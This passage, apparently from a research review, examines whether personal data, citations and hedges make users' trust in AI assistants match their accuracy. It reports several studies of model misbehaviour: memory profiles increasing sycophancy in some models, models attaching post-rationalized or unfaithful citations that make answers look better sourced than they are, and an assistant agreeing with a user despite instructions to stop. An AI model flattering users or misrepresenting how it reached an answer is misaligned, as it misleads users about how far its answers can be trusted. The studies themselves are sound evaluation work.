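Both tests also used an early version of the feature. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that OpenAI later renamed it and moved it into the main ChatGPT app. OpenAI says that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test of difficult health tasks, and that physicians tried the feature with connected data before release. The benchmark result shows that newer models are better at health questions, but it does not isolate the effect of a user's records.

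Personal data surely make answers much more correct for simple lookups and sums, such as the objective questions that Merrill and colleagues used. The gain is unknown for questions such as whether a user's heart is in good shape, because none of these tests checked the same model's answers to the same health questions both with and without the user's records.

### The gain by type of question

| Type of question | Comparison | Change in accuracy |
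|---|---|---|
| Facts from past conversations | GPT-4.1 mini with a summary or the full transcript | +50 points |
| A person's unstated preferences | 54 models with or without a daily log | +12 points, perhaps less with real logs alone |
| How the user wants the assistant to behave | Four models with retrieved memories or none | No improvement |
| General knowledge and reasoning | Three models with or without a profile | A fall of up to 4.3% |
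| Whether the user behaved badly | Five models with or without a memory profile | 16 to 45 points more sycophancy in three models, no significant change in two |
| Health judgments from records | No direct comparison | Unknown |

These figures indicate how much users' trust should rise. A user who trusts an assistant 12 points more on questions about their own preferences may be well calibrated, but almost all of the same increase on general knowledge questions would be unwarranted.

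An average can hide differences between types of question. Suppose a fifth of someone's questions ask for facts from their records, and accuracy on these rises by 50 points. The rest are general questions, and accuracy on those falls by 2.5 points. Overall accuracy then rises by eight points. If the user's belief in every answer also rises by eight points, the excess trust gain is zero. Yet belief has risen 42 points too little for the questions about their records and 10.5 points too much for the general ones. Researchers who take belief from one study and accuracy from another therefore need to match the types of question before comparing the two.

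## Experiments on citations and other signs of a source

Users can rarely tell which types of question an assistant answers well, but they can see whether an answer comes with a source. Opening the source might help them believe right answers and doubt wrong ones. But a number in brackets or a small Gmail icon might also reassure people who never open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments indicating that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, and that citations can raise trust even when they offer weak support.

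### Trust in answers with links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

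Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to have produced most of the increase.

GPT-4 wrote each answer before the search engine looked for pages, so these citations could not have made the answers more accurate. Any trust that came from merely seeing a citation was therefore excessive.

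Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In their statistical model, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference that could easily be chance and that the researchers did not directly test across all the answers. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Someone who rates one answer generously probably rates the others generously too, so even the main result is less certain than the published margins of error imply.

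Li and Aral (2025) provide better evidence on bad links. They preregistered their experiment on AI search, publishing the plan before they collected the data, and used a large sample chosen to represent the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search. Reference links raised their trust in AI search, even when the links were incorrect or invented.

Li and Aral also tested uncertainty highlighting, which marks how confident the model is in what it has written. It made people less willing to trust and share the results, whether the model's confidence was high or low. People may have taken any mention of confidence as a reminder that the model can be wrong. A general drop in trust would help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if trust fell further for the wrong ones.

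### Why people who check trust less

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. The researchers counted this as checking, although it showed only the page's address. Answers that people checked had lower trust ratings.

This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the citations at random but let participants decide whether to check them. Checking might have lowered trust by revealing an irrelevant address. Just as plausibly, people checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues expected this, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Some questions, such as those about a disputed historical event, may also make people both more doubtful and more curious about the source.

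The researchers also looked at whether people who checked a citation and found it was random trusted the next few answers less. They had expected a drop in trust but detected none. This fits the idea that doubt led to checking, but few people checked, so the study could have missed a modest drop. To measure the effect of checking itself, an experiment would have to choose at random which answers participants must check.

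### Sources that helped people reject wrong answers

Results are more favorable when the sources are good and the question has a clear answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Half of the answers had three clickable links and, independently, half had an explanation, so the researchers could compare answers with links alone to answers with neither.

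| Outcome, for answers without an explanation | No links | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Participants' own accuracy overall | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| Confidence in final answer when Theta was right (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.50 |
| Confidence in final answer when Theta was wrong (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.43 |

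Links barely changed how often participants agreed with Theta overall (about 73% without links and 71% with them), but they did change which answers participants agreed with. Without links, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With links, they followed right answers slightly more often.

Links improved participants' decisions but also raised their confidence, including on the questions that Theta got wrong. With links, participants answered only 32% of those questions correctly, yet their average confidence was 5.43 out of 7. Participants were rating their confidence in their own final answers, so the ratings don't quite measure how accurate they thought Theta was.

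Links helped less when the answer also included an explanation, as real assistants' answers usually do. Adding links to explained answers reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. Explanations without links made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong.

Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". This was a mistake in this experiment, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links.

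Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found an even larger benefit, but under conditions that made a benefit easier to achieve. Crowd workers compared two answers, one designed to be better, and said which they trusted more. They then judged the same pair again with added information about sources or coverage. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing this information and in 165 after.

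The added information was always true, and it often revealed which answer was worse. In the tests of source attribution, the better answer came with supporting passages, while the weaker one carried a notice that it had "no traceable origin". Few real assistants attach such a notice to their own answers. The study also had only 21 participants, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the results depend heavily on those six.

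### Questions of opinion

Sources may matter less when people don't think a question has a right answer. Łajewska and Balog's participants often mentioned sources when explaining their choices on factual questions, but tended to dismiss them on subjective ones. "Sources are not needed for subjective questions," one wrote. Łajewska and Balog call this contrast preliminary. It comes from written comments, not from a test that varied only the type of question.

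The pattern was similar for political questions. In a 2025 experiment, 66 Americans who described themselves as liberal or conservative looked at screenshots of chatbot answers about abortion, gun laws and four other divisive topics. Each answer took a liberal, moderate or conservative position, and half had citations. Citations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the answer matched the participant's politics. Agreement mattered much more, as answers that confirmed participants' views scored about 0.55 points higher out of 7 for trust in the chatbot's performance, and 0.97 points higher for trust in its morality, than answers that challenged them.

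With only 66 people giving six sets of ratings each, this experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Ding and colleagues found, which was 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, or about a quarter of a point on a seven-point one. Participants also saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open the citations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreement matters than that citations don't. Moderate answers scored about as well as confirming ones, so people may have penalized answers from the other side more than they rewarded answers from their own.

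If an assistant cites a user's own notes to support something the user already believes, a rise in trust might come mostly from the agreement rather than the citation. An experiment on personal citations should therefore include answers that contradict the user's beliefs.

### When sources help and when they backfire

Two conditions could reconcile most of these results: whether people open the source, and whether the source then reveals the error.

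Suppose people accept 70% of an assistant's wrong answers when there are no links. Links make the answers look more credible, so people accept 75% of the wrong answers when they miss the error, and none when they discover it. If people open the links for a quarter of the wrong answers, and half of those links reveal the error, they discover 12.5% of the errors and accept about 66% of the wrong answers. If they open the links for only a tenth of the wrong answers, they discover 5% of the errors and accept about 71%, slightly more than without links. In this invented example, links increase overreliance unless people discover at least one error in 15.

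The experiments differ in how often participants checked citations and in how much a check could reveal about the answer. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link in 26% of the cases where they could. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, and a yes-or-no question is fairly easy to check against such a page. Ding and colleagues' participants looked at the address for about 10% of answers. A random address, or an invented link that leads nowhere, shows that the citation is bad but not whether the answer is wrong.

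In everyday products, users probably don't open most citations. Participants in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. People also differ widely in how often they click. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one in every answer that had links.

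When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a link still usually answered incorrectly. They got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Some may have skimmed the page, or clicked on a link that didn't settle the question.

The accuracy gap between people who clicked links and people who didn't (37% versus 24%) is also a correlation, since careful people may be more likely both to click and to reason well. Even if clicking caused the whole gap, it would account for only about three of the eight points by which links improved accuracy on these questions, averaged over answers with and without explanations. People who had links but didn't click were right slightly more often than people who had no links (24% versus 20%), perhaps by chance or because the links themselves gave clues. Opening and exposure could plausibly explain why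 the studies disagree, but no experiment here randomly assigned people to open sources or not.

A source display can also affect trust and reliance differently. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches an AI's claims to evidence in research papers, and reports lower trust but no significant change in reliance.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Readers who open a source can check whether it supports an answer, but not whether the model used it to produce that answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents. Document 1 says that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 says that Berlin has the best nightlife.

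If the model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1, the citation is correct because the document supports the answer. It is also faithful if the model got the answer from that document. But the model may instead have drawn the answer from its training and attached document 1 because the document matched. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of correct but unfaithful citation post-rationalization. If the model cited document 2 merely because it mentions Berlin, the citation would be unfaithful and incorrect. A reader can catch the incorrect citation by opening document 2, but the faithful and unfaithful citations of document 1 look identical.

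For the capital of Germany, it hardly matters which of these happened, because a correct citation lets the reader confirm the fact however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more when readers take a citation as an account of how the model reached its answer. One participant in an interview study by Kim and colleagues said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation". Someone who thinks this way might conclude that the assistant works carefully from documents, and so trust its next answer more.

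The stakes are higher in medicine. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a model that states a drug interaction it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The reader may think the answer came from the document, when the model would have given the same answer without it. If what the model learned were wrong, citing a passage about the same drug could make the error look well researched.

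All the links in Ding and colleagues' experiment were unfaithful in this sense, including the relevant ones, because the search engine added them after the answer was finished. Participants had no way to know this, and they trusted answers with links more.

### How often citations are unfaithful

Researchers can't determine faithfulness by reading an answer, so they change what the model sees and check how the citation or the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues found in 2024 that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they tested an older model, and newer measurements are lower.

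In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) improved on the earlier method. They gave a model a question and five passages and recorded which passage it cited. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

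In the standard version of the model they tested, 14.0% and 14.8% of citations moved in this way on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Training that rewarded correct answers did not make citations more faithful in three search agents built on the same model.

These rates show how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They do not capture every unfaithful citation, because a model could answer from memory and still cite the original passage both times. All four models were also small, with 7 billion parameters, and came from a base model released in 2024, so current assistants may do better or worse.

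The study by van Dort and Heuss helps explain why a few words can matter so much. They ran another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs to see which parts affected whether it added a citation. Whether it did depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the parts that favored citing, the model added more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on accuracy. At least in this model, answering and citing seem to be partly separate processes.

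Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, extended the question to recordings, videos and documents that contain images, which are closer to what people keep on their phones. They asked three models to cite a source after each sentence. To find out how much a piece of material mattered, they hid it, for example by replacing a second of sound with silence, and measured how much less likely the model's response became. They compared the cited material with an equal amount chosen by OmniTrace, a method that picks the parts of the input that the model gave the most weight while writing.

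With audio, hiding the material that OmniTrace chose affected Qwen2.5-Omni's responses 3.1 times as much as hiding the material that the model itself cited. The ratio was 1.7 for documents and about 1 for video. So the material that the model cited often mattered less to the response than material it did not cite, but its citations were still better than random choices.

In all three models, the cited parts of audio recordings mattered less than the parts OmniTrace chose. Results for videos and documents differed across models, and in MiniCPM-o 4.5 the cited parts mattered more. A user therefore can't assume that citations are equally faithful across assistants, or across types of file in the same assistant.

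In 32 of the 120 audio responses where Qwen2.5-Omni cited a time span, it copied the example span from the instructions. Asking the model for citations also reduced its accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%. Asking for citations can therefore change the actual accuracy of answers as well as their perceived accuracy.

### Citations of a user's own files

These experiments used web pages, published documents and clips that did not belong to the participants. Applying their results to an assistant that cites someone's own email, photos or sleep records is an inference.

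Owners' knowledge of their own lives may help them spot a bad citation. If an assistant says that a dentist appointment is on Thursday and cites an email from a gym, the owner can see from the subject line that something is wrong. A random web address is harder to judge. A familiar photo or message also takes less effort to read than an unfamiliar article.

But owners may also see less need to check the source. One of the main reasons to open a link on the web is to see whether the source is real, and someone who remembers getting a message from their doctor has no reason to wonder about that. Łajewska and Balog found that some participants overlooked or dismissed the added information when they felt confident in their own knowledge of a topic. People may be equally confident about their own lives, including details they misremember.

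Opening the record would also reveal only some kinds of error.

| Error in the answer | What the user would find in the cited record |
|---|---|
| The assistant misread a number | A different number |
| The assistant used an old test result instead of a newer one | The number in the answer |
| The watch recorded the night incorrectly | The number in the answer |
| The assistant drew the wrong conclusion from correct numbers | The numbers in the answer, but no support for the conclusion |

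Only a misread number clearly conflicts with the cited record. In the next two cases, a user who opens the record will find that it agrees with the wrong answer, and may believe the answer more. They would catch the old test result only by noticing its date or remembering the newer test. In the invented example above, links did no harm as long as people discovered one error in 15. If the error were visible in only a fifth of the cited records, people would have to open a third of them to discover that many, which is more often than participants opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

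Wrong conclusions may be the most common problem for health questions, and those conclusions may have no citations. Wallat and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model was asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The model attached three citations to the book's title, which was already in the question, and none to its answer of three months. An assistant might likewise cite a user's bedtimes and coffee purchases but give no source for its claim that the coffee is ruining their sleep.

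Unfaithful citations would probably also take a different form with personal files. A model can't get a user's bedtime last Tuesday from its training, as it could the capital of Germany. So when it states the bedtime correctly, it probably used a record or something the user told it, though perhaps not the record it cites. But training does cover general claims, such as that late coffee can disturb sleep, so a model could write that conclusion first and then look for nights that fit. If it cites three bad nights, the user can check that each one happened, but can't tell whether the model took into account the nights when they drank coffee and slept well.

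## What people do and say outside the laboratory

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a field study, gave an assistant readings from its users' bodies, which none of the controlled trials above did. Sixty adults from a university community talked with a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. Half wore an Oura Ring, a finger sensor that tracks sleep, heart rate and activity. Their chatbot drew on the ring's data as well as on summaries of earlier conversations. The other half had a chatbot that drew only on the earlier conversations.

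### A chatbot with data from a ring

The ring produced about 160 measurements a day, too many to put into the chatbot's instructions. A simple program therefore compared the previous day's measurements with the wearer's own average and described each change in a sentence, treating changes under 5% as stable. GPT-4.1 mini, the model behind both chatbots, turned these sentences and the conversation summary into a cautious account of how the person seemed to be doing. The chatbot used this material to open the next conversation and to choose a coping exercise, such as slow breathing, from a list of 48. It mentioned activity in 71.8% of sessions and sleep in 68.0%.

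| Outcome | With ring data | Conversations only | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised tailored responses | 44.4% | 14.3% | Yes |
| Praised the chatbot's memory or use of data | 40.7% | 0% | Yes |
| Agreed that it understood their situation accurately | 62.1% | 39.3% | No |
| Found its suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% | No |
| Average fall in stress score (out of 40) | 3.4 points | 0.8 points | No |

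The ring data seem to have made the chatbot feel more personal, but the two groups rated the recommendations about equally. Both chatbots chose from the same 48 exercises, so the data could change which exercise a person got but could not add a new one. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people also noticed the personalization but did not rate the chatbot as more competent.

Of the people who answered the written questions, 12 of the 27 ring wearers praised tailored responses, compared with four of the 28 others, so this difference rests on few people. A statistical model estimated that stress fell 2.3 points more in the ring group over 12 sessions, but the margin of error just includes zero. Some of that difference may also arise because the ring group started out slightly more stressed, and people who score high once tend to score closer to average the next time.

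Shimgekar and colleagues assigned people to the chatbots based on which of two campus flyers they had answered, the supply of rings, and quotas, rather than at random. One flyer invited people to "experience a smart wearable ring", so the ring group may have included more people who already liked wearables and expected them to help.

The two chatbots also opened conversations differently. The ring version wrote a new opening each time from the person's data, while the other used a fixed template that repeated what the person had just written about their stress. A template soon sounds mechanical, so some of the praise for tailored responses may be due to the fresh openings rather than the ring's measurements. A fairer comparison would have let the second chatbot write its own openings from the conversation summaries and given everyone a ring, since wearing one may itself make people think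 more about their bodies.

Using real data did not prevent errors. Among the ring wearers who answered, 48.1% reported problems with the sensor or the tracking, such as runs logged as swimming. The chatbot could also misread good data. One person reported sleeping well and getting a high score from the ring, but the chatbot called their sleep bad. The comparison with a personal average might explain this. If someone who usually sleeps nine hours sleeps eight, the program would report an 11% drop, although eight hours is a good night.

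The researchers checked 15 of the ring group's conversations for false statements, each from a different, randomly chosen participant, and found no claim about the body that the data did not support. This is reassuring, but the sample was small. If 18% of all the conversations contained an unsupported claim, a random 15 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The check also could not detect the ring's own mistakes, because a remark about swimming would match the data even if the ring had recorded swimming in error.

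Participants could sometimes correct the chatbot from what they knew of their own lives. After one person blamed themselves for a few unproductive days, the chatbot linked their higher activity and lower recovery to stress. The person replied that they had spent the energy traveling with their partner. Other claims were harder to check. One participant came to believe that poor sleep drove their daily stress, and another that they could be stressed without noticing. Both may be right, but nobody tested either conclusion.

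The study can't be used to calculate an excess trust gain because its questionnaire had no item on trust in the chatbot and there was no answer key for the recommendations. The closest item to perceived accuracy was the one about understanding, and the ring group's higher ratings on it could be due to chance.

### How often users question an answer

In everyday use, someone who doubts an answer can ask about it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, also from November 2026, measured how often people do this, using 489,283 assistant answers, each paired with the user's next message. Some came from conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats.

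The study defined scrutiny as checking or challenging an answer. Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" Challenging means disputing the answer or offering a correction. A user who carried on without doing either counted as accepting the answer. The researchers excluded replies that did not engage with a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs. Users scrutinized the answer in 28.7% of them.

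The researchers compared answers of similar length, from the same model or platform, in conversations that had started on similar topics. Scrutiny was more common after several kinds of answer:

- When an answer included a web address, users were about 1.7 times as likely to check it, relative to accepting it, and 1.9 times as likely to challenge it.
- When the assistant partly refused a request, the ratios were 1.8 for checking and 2.1 for challenging.
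- When the assistant suggested verifying something, both were about 1.2.
- When it expressed uncertainty, they were only 1.10 and 1.04.

Web addresses may have accompanied skepticism without causing it. An assistant may give links because the user has just asked for evidence, or because the conversation has moved on to something disputed. The researchers controlled only for the topic of the first message, so they could not rule this out. The features of an answer also predicted the user's reaction poorly, with an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did somewhat better, at 0.592.

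Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of requests for technical help, compared with 5.2% of requests for help with writing. One likely reason is that people notice broken code more easily than a weak paragraph. If so, users of personal assistants may question a wrong appointment time, which they will discover on the day, much more often than a wrong explanation of their tiredness.

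In the same records, language that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority appeared in 31.9% of answers, although the researchers estimated that a third of these matches were false. Only 1.33% contained a web address. An assistant that writes "based on your data" without showing the data likewise assures its user that there is evidence without providing it.

These transcripts can't show whether people trusted the assistant appropriately. They don't record which answers were correct, so users could have questioned 28.7% of the answers and still accepted most of the wrong ones. Some who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. People who gave up on an assistant without replying are missing. The study also did not separate answers that used personal data from those that did not.

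### How often users open a source

Browsing records fill one of these gaps by showing when someone leaves an AI answer for another page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

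The 1% figure may be slightly low, because Pew reran the searches in April to estimate what people had seen and counted only the first three sources in each summary. But even a figure several times higher would be well below the 26% of cases in which Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link. Those participants were answering hard questions in an experiment, while many everyday searches are trivial or have an answer that people half know.

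Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and questions, which might have led to fewer clicks anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Pew's data to account for this and for differences between users. Pages with summaries still had fewer clicks on ordinary results, though the researchers did not claim that the summaries were the cause.

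A later experiment supplies that causal evidence by using a browser extension to randomly give people Google with or without AI summaries (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that, among more than 1,000 users, the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by about 39.8% without making people any more satisfied with their searches. People who get a summary are therefore less likely to see another page that might contradict it.

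*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The ChatGPT figure isn't quite a rate of opening sources, because many sessions would have had no sources to open, such as those where someone wanted a poem or a formula. PPC Land, describing what appears to be an earlier version of the study, reports that 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link out of it in ten months. The data covered only desktop computers, and a session without a click could mean that the user was satisfied, gave up or made a visit that the tracking missed.

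People's accounts seem compatible with these records. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a representative UK survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That is close to the quarter of US households that had done so at least once. The survey figure doesn't measure how often people click, though, because someone who clicks once a month can truthfully say that they click on links.

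These rates matter for the invented example in the discussion of citations, where links increased overreliance unless people caught at least one in every 15 errors. If people opened the sources of only 1% of wrong answers, they would catch too few errors even if every source exposed the mistake. They might open sources more often when an answer looks wrong, so the rate for wrong answers could be higher than the average. None of these records measures how often people tap the icon that leads to their own email or photo.

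### What users say about reliability

Researchers can also study trust by asking people about the assistants they already use. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people in the US and UK who had customized an assistant to write about why they did so and what changed. Customization is broader than personal grounding. Some participants had the assistant remember their preferences and circumstances, while others only changed its tone or told it to cite credible sources.

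About 24% of participants said they had wanted a more trustworthy or reliable assistant. After customizing their assistants, 79% described better support, mostly with practical tasks. Participants often called the assistants more accurate, and one claimed "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". Several said they were more confident in the answers because they had set the assistant's tone, values, sources or limits themselves.

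Customization may well have improved the answers. An assistant that knows which software someone uses can avoid giving instructions for a different program. But users may also call an answer accurate when they mean it was what they wanted. One participant was sure that the assistant would "double check and triple check its answers" because they had told it to. Such an instruction does not guarantee that the assistant will check anything, and another participant complained that their assistant kept agreeing with them despite instructions to stop.

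The effort of customizing an AI could by itself raise trust. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customized an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. If this happens with everyday assistants, users who have spent time refining their instructions might excuse errors that would have annoyed them in the standard version.

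The study also included only people who had customized an assistant in some lasting way, and people who tried customization and saw no benefit may have been less likely to qualify. Even within this group, opinions differed. One participant thought that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system".

A much larger survey linked personalization to trust. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used AI chatbots for emotional support. Participants rated how personalized, private, humanlike and biased the chatbot seemed, and how much they trusted it. When ratings of privacy, humanlikeness and bias were equal, people who rated personalization one standard deviation higher trusted the chatbot about 0.26 standard deviations more. The link between privacy and trust was almost twice as strong,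 at 0.49.

The researchers write that personalization and privacy "drive" trust, but their data can't establish this. Everyone gave all the ratings in one sitting, so people who liked their chatbot may have rated it well on everything. Trust could also increase personalization, because someone who trusts a chatbot tells it more about their marriage, and it can then give more personal advice. The sample also excluded anyone who did not use chatbots for emotional support, so it probably included few people who distrusted them from the start.

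For this survey, the researchers treated trust as a sense that the relationship with the chatbot is safe and honest, not as a belief that its advice is correct.

The link was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands, and was not significant in the UK and US. Two of the trials that found no benefit from personalization, by Kirk and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, took place in the UK. National differences might explain part of the disagreement between surveys and experiments. However, the survey measured perceived personalization and the trials varied actual personalization, so they could disagree even within one country. A randomized trial in several countries would show whether the national difference is real.

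### Professionals who check drafts about other people

Unlike people who read about their own sleep, doctors who use AI to answer their patients can judge the medical content but may not remember the patient. More than 100 US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, in some cases through tools built into the electronic record.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to common questions. Four drafts had serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed signs of a possible blood clot and of diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

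At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Doctors might accept a faulty draft because they believe it reflects the patient's record, because they are short of time, or because they tend to accept automated advice of any kind (automation bias). The simulation had only one group of doctors, so it can't measure how much each reason contributed. But the result could be explained without any belief that the draft reflects the record. Outdated vaccine advice is a mistake about medicine in general, which a doctor could recognize without knowing anything about the patient.

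Automation bias seems more likely to have played a part. The other 14 drafts had no serious errors, and the researchers suggest that doctors became less vigilant as they read one acceptable draft after another. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

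The radiologists could see the patient's image the whole time and still followed bad advice about it. This is discouraging if assistants are meant to protect users by showing them their own records. The conditions were exceptionally bad, though, because the suggestions were perfect at first and then wrong 30% of the time.

Doctors appear more selective in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the electronic records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, and clinicians had to edit almost all drafts before sending them.

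Doctors may have found the drafts too long, or found it quicker to write their own, so low use does not prove that they were looking for errors. In one live study, summarized in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. A rushed doctor might therefore send a draft unread or ignore it completely. Edits do not prove careful checking either, since a doctor can shorten a message and leave the wrong dose in it.

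Researchers could isolate the effect of trust in the data by giving doctors identical drafts, with and without a note that the AI had used the patient's record, and varying how long they have to review them. If the note led doctors to miss more errors even when they had plenty of time, neither haste nor a general tendency to accept automated advice would explain the difference.

AI scribes, which write up a medical visit from what the doctor and patient said, are a natural comparison because the doctor was in the room. In interviews for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians said they trusted the notes but checked them, and some admitted they probably trusted them too much. One physician assumed the notes were accurate even for visits in languages they did not speak.

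## Tests of interface signals that aim to match trust to accuracy

In ordinary use, people rarely open an assistant's sources, and doctors may approve drafts with serious errors. An interface could help by signaling which answers deserve more doubt. The signal might be a hedge such as "I'm not sure", a confidence label, a layout of the evidence, or a pause before the user can accept the answer.

A good signal lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. A signal that lowers trust in all answers equally can still shrink the calibration gap, which makes it look more useful than it is. In this invented example, an assistant gets 70% of its answers right, and users initially give every answer an 85% chance of being right.

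| Signal | Belief in right answers | Belief in wrong answers | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | +15 |
| A warning on every answer | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| A warning mostly on wrong answers | 82% | 42% | 0 |

Both warnings bring average belief down to 70%, but a warning on every answer doesn't help users choose which ones to reject. Uncertainty highlighting had a similar weakness in Li and Aral's test of AI search, where it lowered trust whether the model's confidence was high or low. The links in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment came closer to matching trust to accuracy, because people followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

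Even a signal that meets the standard can do harm if the assistant is usually right. Suppose a signal leads people to reject an extra 10% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones. If half of 100 answers are wrong, people avoid five errors and lose two or three good answers. If only ten are wrong, they avoid one error and lose four or five good answers. In the experiments below, the AI got between a quarter and half of the questions wrong, so the gains may not carry over to a more accurate product.

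### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people in the US. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most people would not know, and could look up anything. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong.

One AI group saw only plain answers. Another saw a first-person hedge on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The last saw an impersonal hedge on half of them, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

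People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people who saw only plain answers. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not a significant improvement over plain answers. People without AI got 74.2% right. First-person hedges therefore prevented most of the loss in accuracy caused by an assistant that was wrong half the time, but people who saw them still did no better than people without AI.

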